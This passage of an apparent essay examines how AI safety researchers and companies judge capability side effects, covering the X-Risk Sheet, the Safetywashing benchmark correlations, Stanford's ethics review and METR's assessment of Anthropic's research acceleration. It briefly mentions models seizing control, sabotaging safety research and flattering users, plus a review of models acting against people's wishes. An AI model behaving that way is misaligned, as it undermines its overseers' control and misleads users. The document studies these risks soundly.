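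A crux is not much use unless it is precise. Ngo's own crux is that research is robustly valuable if people of high integrity do it in pursuit of deep scientific understanding. This would be hard to disprove, because he can always decide that a harmful project was not deep enough or that the people behind it lacked integrity.

Marks's plan is more specific but has a different weakness. He hopes each generation of AI will refrain from seizing control and be useful enough to help make the next one safe. Ngo objects that nobody can measure how close a model is to seizing control, so the plan could seem to be working until it suddenly fails. Marks might do better to let his view depend on a result he can observe earlier, such as how often models sabotage the safety research they are supposed to help with.

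Ngo also advises researchers to act as if they were choosing for many people besides themselves, because others copy them and people with similar worries tend to reason alike. In the invented case of the compute-saving method, the safety team would have to consider the combined effect of its own work and its rival's. But this principle doesn't always favour restraint. One commenter expected that if every safety-minded researcher left the AI companies, the people who remained would build AI with less care.

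Ngo goes further, proposing that the community treat any appeal to an uncheckable counterfactual as a rationalisation unless the person making it has demonstrated integrity, for example by criticising an employer. A commenter objected that this would demand too much conformity and rule out good projects. Ngo's proposal would also make the strength of an argument depend on who offers it. Cruxes avoid this problem because anyone can check whether a stated belief turned out to be true.

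Christiano could try it now that he has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. He could state what he expects to achieve there, by when, and what would persuade him that he had been wrong to join.

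## Safety papers that report their own capability effects, and a test of such reports

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask authors whether their work will speed up AI, which NeurIPS and ICML don't ask. Their 2022 guide includes an "X-Risk Sheet", a questionnaire about existential risk (the risk of a disaster that would permanently curtail humanity's potential). Several teams of safety researchers have filled it in and printed their answers in an appendix.

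### The questions about capabilities

Six of the 15 items concern general capabilities, and two of these require a written answer. Authors first explain how their work improves safety more than it improves capabilities. They then name a way it could speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call a devil's advocate question. The question is worded as if such a way exists, so authors can't simply answer no. It resembles the request to list weaknesses, which nearly removed bias in the mock lawsuit, except that these answers are public.

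The other four items are boxes to tick. Authors tick the first if their work advances tasks that people usually regard as capabilities research. The second covers a long list of general goals, including efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and following clear instructions. Authors tick the third if general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in people, since the skill may also go with general intelligence in machines. The fourth is for work that improves safety alongside other capabilities or by improving them. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a tick as evidence of a side effect, but not as decisive evidence against the work. They do not ask authors how large the effect is or how soon others would have caused it.

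### How authors have answered

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for contradictions in a model's answers when nobody can tell whether the answers are right. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. They wrote on the sheet, "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper", and ticked none of the four boxes. They conceded that someone might improve capabilities while trying to make models pass their tests, but thought this applied to all research on evaluation and was not particularly likely in their case.

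Leaving ideas out is more than most authors do about a side effect. But Fluri and colleagues also note that many existing training methods reward models for consistency, so a developer could try using their published tests for training. Their chess results suggest that consistency and ability are linked. When they let a chess engine search eight times as many positions, which makes it stronger, its contradictions fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

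*Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper about reading and controlling what happens inside a model, states that the work "mainly improves transparency and control". Playing devil's advocate, the researchers suggested that it might make people less worried about deceptive AI, which could encourage companies or countries to race harder. That is a real possibility, but it concerns people's reactions to the research. A more direct side effect would be developers using better control to build more useful models.

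*A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) argues that it promotes safety because it tells people who improve capabilities to consider safety first. This answer is so general that it would fit almost any paper that recommends caution.

*The Expertise Problem* contains the most candid self-assessment. Asked how their work helped safety more than capabilities, the researchers said they hoped to "increase the capabilities of RLHF", which could then help with tasks such as alignment research. The safety benefit they claimed was itself a capability gain. They added that their work did not directly advance any applied task, but that better reward models could hasten existential risk.

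These answers are hard to check against later uses of the work. A later team may improve a model and cite a paper that didn't cause the improvement, or use a paper's idea without citing it. Hendrycks and Mazeika allow a limited comparison because they filled in example sheets for papers already in circulation.

One of these papers was about adversarial training, which trains a neural network on inputs altered to fool it. The method made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images, and they took considerably more computation to train, so its inventors could reasonably have denied any capability gain. Other researchers later used it to improve the overall performance of language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention this improvement but leave the boxes for general tasks and goals unticked, because it came from other people's work and seemed to have little further potential.

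Another example was their own research on anomaly detection, or recognising inputs unlike those a model has seen before. They thought it might eventually help models choose which examples to learn from, but had seen little such use by 2022. On that evidence, a forecast of a small side effect would have been correct so far.

Their most revealing example is Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games that they and others had built to test whether AI agents behave morally. To finish the experiments in a reasonable time, the team had modified a widely used software library so that GPT-2 generated text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge on the sheet that this "contributes to general capabilities research". Efficiency is on the list of general goals, but they left that box unticked too, explaining that the change was a minor part of the work and that other tools already offered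 similar speed-ups. They are probably right that the effect was small, but a reader who looked only at the boxes would not learn that there had been one.

### Hendrycks's rule

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and suggest that more cautious researchers avoid capability side effects altogether. Hendrycks has since argued for the stricter policy as a general rule, with researchers aiming for minimal side effects. He agrees that the balance is what ultimately matters, but doesn't trust researchers to weigh it. The effects are uncertain, companies compete, and making models more capable is lucrative, so motivated reasoning will tend to favour whatever people already want to build. Drink-driving laws similarly set a fixed limit instead of letting each driver decide, even though some people can drive safely above it.

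Christiano objected that the rule excludes useful work. Suppose one project yields 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capability, while another takes the same effort and yields 1 unit of safety and no capability. The rule favours the second, but the first is better unless a unit of capability does more than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good. Christiano also thought the rule would give up realistic safety methods for only a small delay. Like Marks, he argued that safety work often makes AI products more valuable.

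Hendrycks replies that making a product more valuable is different from making AI generally more capable. He accepts that companies will deploy a system sooner if it seems safe, but considers this effect very small compared with that of direct capabilities work. He argues that avoiding every possible acceleration would be self-defeating, since even a public warning about AI may attract investors. He thinks researchers have plenty of safe choices, including most work on adversarial robustness, transparency and anomaly detection. For safety problems that need stronger models, Hendrycks and Mazeika would wait for the rest of the field to build those models before studying the problems.

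Value and capability are harder to separate than this suggests, because the sheet's own list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and following clear instructions, which are what customers pay for. The rule also leaves researchers to decide which side effects are minimal, and motivated reasoning can affect that decision too. The Jiminy Cricket sheet shows how easily an author can find a good reason not to count a side effect. Hendrycks's answer is to rely on measurements. He says that if robustness research turned out to be the best way to raise accuracy on ImageNet, capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should work on something else.

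### A capability score for each model

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Hendrycks and Mazeika were among its co-authors. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as progress on safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

The researchers first made a table of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU, which covers knowledge of many subjects, and GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread, and none counted for more just because its scores varied more. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmark scores on which the models differ most, and took this sum as each model's capability score. It captured 70.8% of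 the variation in the table, so a single number described the models fairly well. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Finally, they arranged each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score, which compares only how the two scores rank the models. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

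Here is an invented example with five models, two capability tests and two safety tests:

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Resisting flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.1 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 35 | −0.2 | 45 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.5 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 1.0 | 55 | 65 |
| E | 80 | 45 | 1.8 | 70 | 50 |

When two capability tests are used and are positively correlated, the method gives them equal weight. Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above average in knowledge and 1.15 above average in maths, so its capability score is (1.41 + 1.15) / √2 = 1.8. From least to most capable, the models are A, C, B, D and E.

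The truthfulness quiz puts the models in almost the same order, with only B and C changing places. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

For the quiz, the squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / 120 = 0.9, or 90%. For resisting flattery, they add up to 18, and the correlation is 10%. A company could therefore expect a better quiz result just from training a more capable model, but it would have no such reason to expect more resistance to flattery.

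### The results in 2024

To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues calculated how strongly the capability benchmarks correlated with one another and found an average of 67.5%. They called correlations below 40% low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
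| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't fill gaps in a story with stereotypes | −37.3% |
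| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Researchers use QuALITY and GPQA in experiments on scalable oversight, and MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment with human preferences. Scores on all four mostly tracked general capability. The results for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena fit the argument that people prefer smarter models. Scores on ETHICS, which team member Hendrycks had helped to create, also tracked general capability.

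Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it tends to do. But they warn against relying on such distinctions without checking the numbers. They also describe the negative correlations as low, which is misleading for sycophancy. That correlation is strong, at −66.8%, and means that more capable models tended to flatter their users more. A team might therefore improve its safety score on such a benchmark by making its model less capable.

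The choice of formula can greatly change the result. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended calibration as a safety goal with few side effects. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, because that score also rewards correct answers. The correlation was only 20.1% with a formula that measures just the gap between confidence and accuracy.

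The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 26 models. If the models were a random sample, the true correlation for ETHICS could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 92%, which is high even at the lower end. For Discrim-Eval, the range would be about −6% to 64%, so its "low" label is much less certain.

### From benchmarks to papers

A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capabilities is a good reason to doubt a company that cites a better score on that benchmark as progress on safety. It does not show that a particular paper made AI more capable, because Ren and colleagues compared finished models that differed in many ways at once. For example, more accurate image classifiers tend to be better at detecting anomalies, but Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods improve anomaly detection without raising accuracy. To isolate a method's effect, researchers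 have to test the same model with and without it, on both safety and capability benchmarks.

Even that experiment would miss some side effects. The hypothetical compute-saving method gives a developer a model with the same scores for 10% less compute, so benchmarks would not show the gain. They would miss the faster text generation in the Jiminy Cricket project for the same reason. The inventors of adversarial training could not have learned from their image classifiers that others would use the idea to improve language models. Benchmark scores also don't show who will adopt a method or how soon a rival would have published it.

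### Later tests

The main result also holds for newer models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own category, though the correlation with capabilities was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were an exception. The findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

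One example from Desai and colleagues is BBQ, a bias benchmark. In 2024, Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results on BBQ's unambiguous questions as a safety measure, although those results correlated 76.8% with capability. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ still tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracks other bias benchmarks, and that it is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

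They also found that a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. Some of the high correlations from 2024 may therefore reflect skill at a type of test. That can't explain all of them, because MT-Bench, which uses a language model to judge free conversation, still correlated at 78.7%.

Small samples are a more serious problem. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, a benchmark on which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Across the first nine models they tested, the rate of correctly recognising harmless records correlated at 0.85 with MMLU scores, which would have made it look like a pure capability measure. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. When they instead averaged performance on harmless and unsafe records, it was 0.71. Authors who want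 to show that their safety measure is independent of capability thus have some freedom to choose a convenient formula or set of models.

Researchers can also choose how to measure capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models misuse dangerous tools, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by the rating from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had classed as an alignment benchmark.

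Safety also has more than one dimension. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) and needed three factors to describe the differences between models: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a method can raise one safety score and lower another. An author who reports a single ratio of safety to capability has to decide which aspects of safety to count.

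A safety benchmark may also need to measure risks that are linked to capability. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that GPT-5 may deserve a worse safety rating than GPT-2 because it can help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 cannot. Developers who dropped every benchmark that correlates with capability, in either direction, would lose some of the tests that show when a more capable model is more dangerous.

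## Self-assessments that outsiders questioned: Stanford and Anthropic

Authors who fill in a NeurIPS checklist or an X-Risk Sheet rarely have to defend their answers. In 2020 Stanford University began requiring applicants for certain AI grants to defend their assessments before they received the money. In 2026 Anthropic let an outside evaluator check its estimate of how much its own models speed up its research. Stanford's applicants assessed possible harm to society, as conference authors do, while Anthropic assessed capability progress itself, across the company's whole research effort rather than for a single paper.

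### Stanford's review before funding

American universities have review boards to protect people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", so most AI research never comes before them. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe their attempt to fill this gap with an Ethics and Society Review, run jointly with a Stanford institute that funds AI projects.

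Applicants submit a statement of a page or more with their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, set out principles for reducing those risks, and explain how the project's design follows them. The instructions ask them to consider "what happens when someone else builds on your work". That could lead a careful applicant to consider a side effect on AI capabilities, although the examples are about issues such as consent and biased data.

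Bernstein and colleagues added the part about design because many early applicants had named possible harms and then argued that these harms were unlikely. Applicants must now also propose a remedy.

The institute first chooses the proposals it would like to fund. At least two professors then read each one, including one from outside the applicants' broad field. They write anonymous comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, but the applicants never see the scores. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must reply. The institute releases the money only when the process is complete. The panel can recommend against funding a project, but the institute makes the final decision.

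In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It required replies from all six applicants for large grants and ten of the 35 applicants for smaller "seed" grants, three of whom went through several rounds. It eventually supported all 41, either because every team found an adequate remedy or because the panel was reluctant to refuse anyone. At least one member had wanted to veto several projects.

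### What the panel noticed and what applicants changed

Bernstein and colleagues compared the seed applicants' statements with the panel's comments. For 26 of the 35 projects (74%), panellists raised at least one issue that the applicants had not discussed:

| Issue | Statements that discussed it | Projects for which panellists added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data or participants | 18 | 6 |
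| Deliberate misuse | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

These figures are unusually direct evidence of what researchers leave out when they judge their own work. They probably overstate how serious the omissions were, because the panellists' job was to look for problems, and they let 18 of the 26 projects proceed without requiring a reply. None of the 14 themes in the analysis mentions the pace of AI progress, though a comment about it could have counted as harm to society.

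One team wanted to build models that interpret remote-sensing data, such as satellite images, for environmental purposes. The researchers acknowledged that authoritarian states might use the models for surveillance, but argued that those states could already collect enough data to train their own, so the project added little risk. Safety researchers make much the same argument about capabilities. The panellists objected that the team was assuming such states would prefer other datasets, and suggested gathering evidence on how people in each area are currently monitored. They did not require a reply, so the team never had to test its assumption.

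The panel was firmer with a team developing a way to measure stress at work. The researchers had promised to take privacy seriously but hadn't explained how. After a meeting and a further exchange, they agreed that every paper from the project would describe their privacy protections and explain why they matter.

Applicants from 23 of the 35 seed projects responded to a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through another review, although 37% of those who had not had to reply to the panel would agree to it only if required.

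The 58% is itself a self-assessment, and "influenced" is vague. Researchers from outside the panel interviewed 16 applicants, and only four could name a concrete change. One of the four had made privacy the main subject of a project on well-being in buildings. Six expected the review to affect their work later, and five saw no effect. The remaining applicant said the comments might have helped if they had come before the team collected its data. Bernstein and colleagues point out that they had not measured applicants' attitudes beforehand, and that a few people had applied because of the review. They planned to ask grant holders for a yearly update, which could show whether teams had kept their promises.

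Expecting a review may have helped as much as the comments themselves. One engineer recalled that the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology to avoid embarrassing itself in front of the panel. Most NeurIPS authors in the 2020 survey spent less time than that, and only after their projects were over. The engineer's account fits Tetlock's finding that people reason more carefully if they know in advance that they will have to justify themselves.

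A medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped with "the hard stuff", which was working out how important each concern was. Judging importance is also most of the difficulty when research might advance AI capabilities as a side effect. A panel of philosophers, sociologists and computer scientists can remind a team that others will build on its work, but would struggle to estimate how much sooner an advance will arrive as a result.

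### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

Anthropic has tried to quantify this for the company as a whole. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic 2023), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that it has revised many times, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company can reach this threshold in either of two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to double the pace of progress, compared with a baseline that is roughly the rate without significant help from AI.

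A doubled pace counts only if it is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and if continuing the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic can either observe the doubling or expect it.

Earlier, in May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording. METR added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed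 up research long before it could fully automate it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the situation as of 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products. Anthropic had revised the threshold since its previous risk report, so it both set the threshold and judged its own work against it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. He also noted that the trust that helps govern the company could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

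Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version, which it showed to METR. Its central estimate was a factor of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". It also thought that the public version of the report understated the acceleration. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

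At that rate, a year brings 1.97 years' worth of ordinary progress, about 11 days short of the threshold. "Less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but most readers would imagine a lower number. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The figure doesn't prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because AI also had to be responsible for a substantial part of the speed-up. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the acceleration in 2025, although it thought its models had since become a key factor in sustaining it. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July. METR therefore objected less to the estimate than to how Anthropic had presented it. The company had told the public whether it thought it had crossed the threshold, but not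 how close it was or how unsure it was.

### What METR found inside the company

METR had much more evidence for a wider investigation published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its evaluators spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, working roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees, and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw data on training, computing power and staffing, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models, but neither requested nor received access to those models.

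Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
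| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR thought most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to what can be concluded from the benchmarks. Anthropic had also made rather slow progress before late 2025, which may make the later pace look more impressive. METR also based its conclusion on other evidence, most of which is not public.

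Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure for their own work. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, they said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait as long for a training run, and may have no better idea of what to try next. In its policy, Anthropic also warns against confusing researchers' productivity with the pace of progress.

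The hardest question was how much of the acceleration would have happened without AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace of model improvement had doubled, it would have been 1.2 times the old pace without AI, and AI added the other 0.8. If the pace had risen to only 1.3 times the old one, AI added 0.24, and if it had tripled, AI added 1.6. The highest of these estimates is nearly seven times the lowest, even before allowing for doubt about the 80%.

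Anthropic's staff also disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now tried far more of them. Authors who estimate a single paper's counterfactual effect have much less data than these staff members had.

### Evidence too useful to publish

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors speed up.

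That reason is itself a claim about a capability side effect, since Anthropic was predicting that publishing proof of its own acceleration would make its competitors speed up too. The prediction is believable because Cottier found that publicity about GPT-3 had done a lot to hasten similar models. But the same redactions protect the company's lead. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

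Outsiders cannot tell which redactions would have been necessary if Anthropic had no commercial interest in them. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", but it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regretted the extent of the redactions, which covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, but accepted them as necessary to get any assessment at all. He also supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. If legislators kept the evidence confidential, they could examine it without revealing it to competitors.

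### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, revised its account of the acceleration several times in its prospectus. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened. On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

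The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' findings, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

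METR may not have changed Anthropic's mind. The company had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold before METR published anything, and both organisations had been studying the same data for weeks. The law may also have influenced Anthropic. Prunkl and colleagues expected companies to play down risks for fear of lawsuits, but in a prospectus that fear encourages disclosure, because investors can sue over an important risk that the company left out.

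Anthropic had good reason to count expected progress. Benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and the company had already missed one acceleration for this reason. But a forecast is harder for others to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts for future models were also among the material that METR saw but could not publish.

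### What the outsiders could see and do

| Review | Evidence | Timing | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's panel | The proposal, the applicants' statement and any replies | Before the project received its grant | Could delay the money and recommend refusal |
| METR on Anthropic's February report | The report and some non-public material | About three months later | Could criticise the report publicly |
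| METR on acceleration | Internal data, interviews and the private August report | During the research, with publication a week after the visit ended | Controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact the evidence |

Unlike NeurIPS's ethics reviewers, Stanford's panel intervened early enough to change a project and had money to bargain with, but it had to rely largely on what applicants told it. METR could compare Anthropic's account with measurements and show that "less than a factor of 2" meant 1.97. But METR could not delay a model or a training run, and its criticism of the August report appeared almost four months after the date the report covered.

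In October METR had also reviewed a different part of the August report, on whether Anthropic's models might act against people's wishes. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on worse terms than their colleagues. They saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Yet the company redacted nothing, probably because the reviewers had seen little that a competitor could use. The investigators with access to training data and forecasts learned much more, but could show the public only a small part of what had convinced them.

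Both reviews also depended on consent. Stanford's researchers could look for another funder if they disliked the panel's demands. METR saw Anthropic's data because the company offered it, and the company could decline individual requests.
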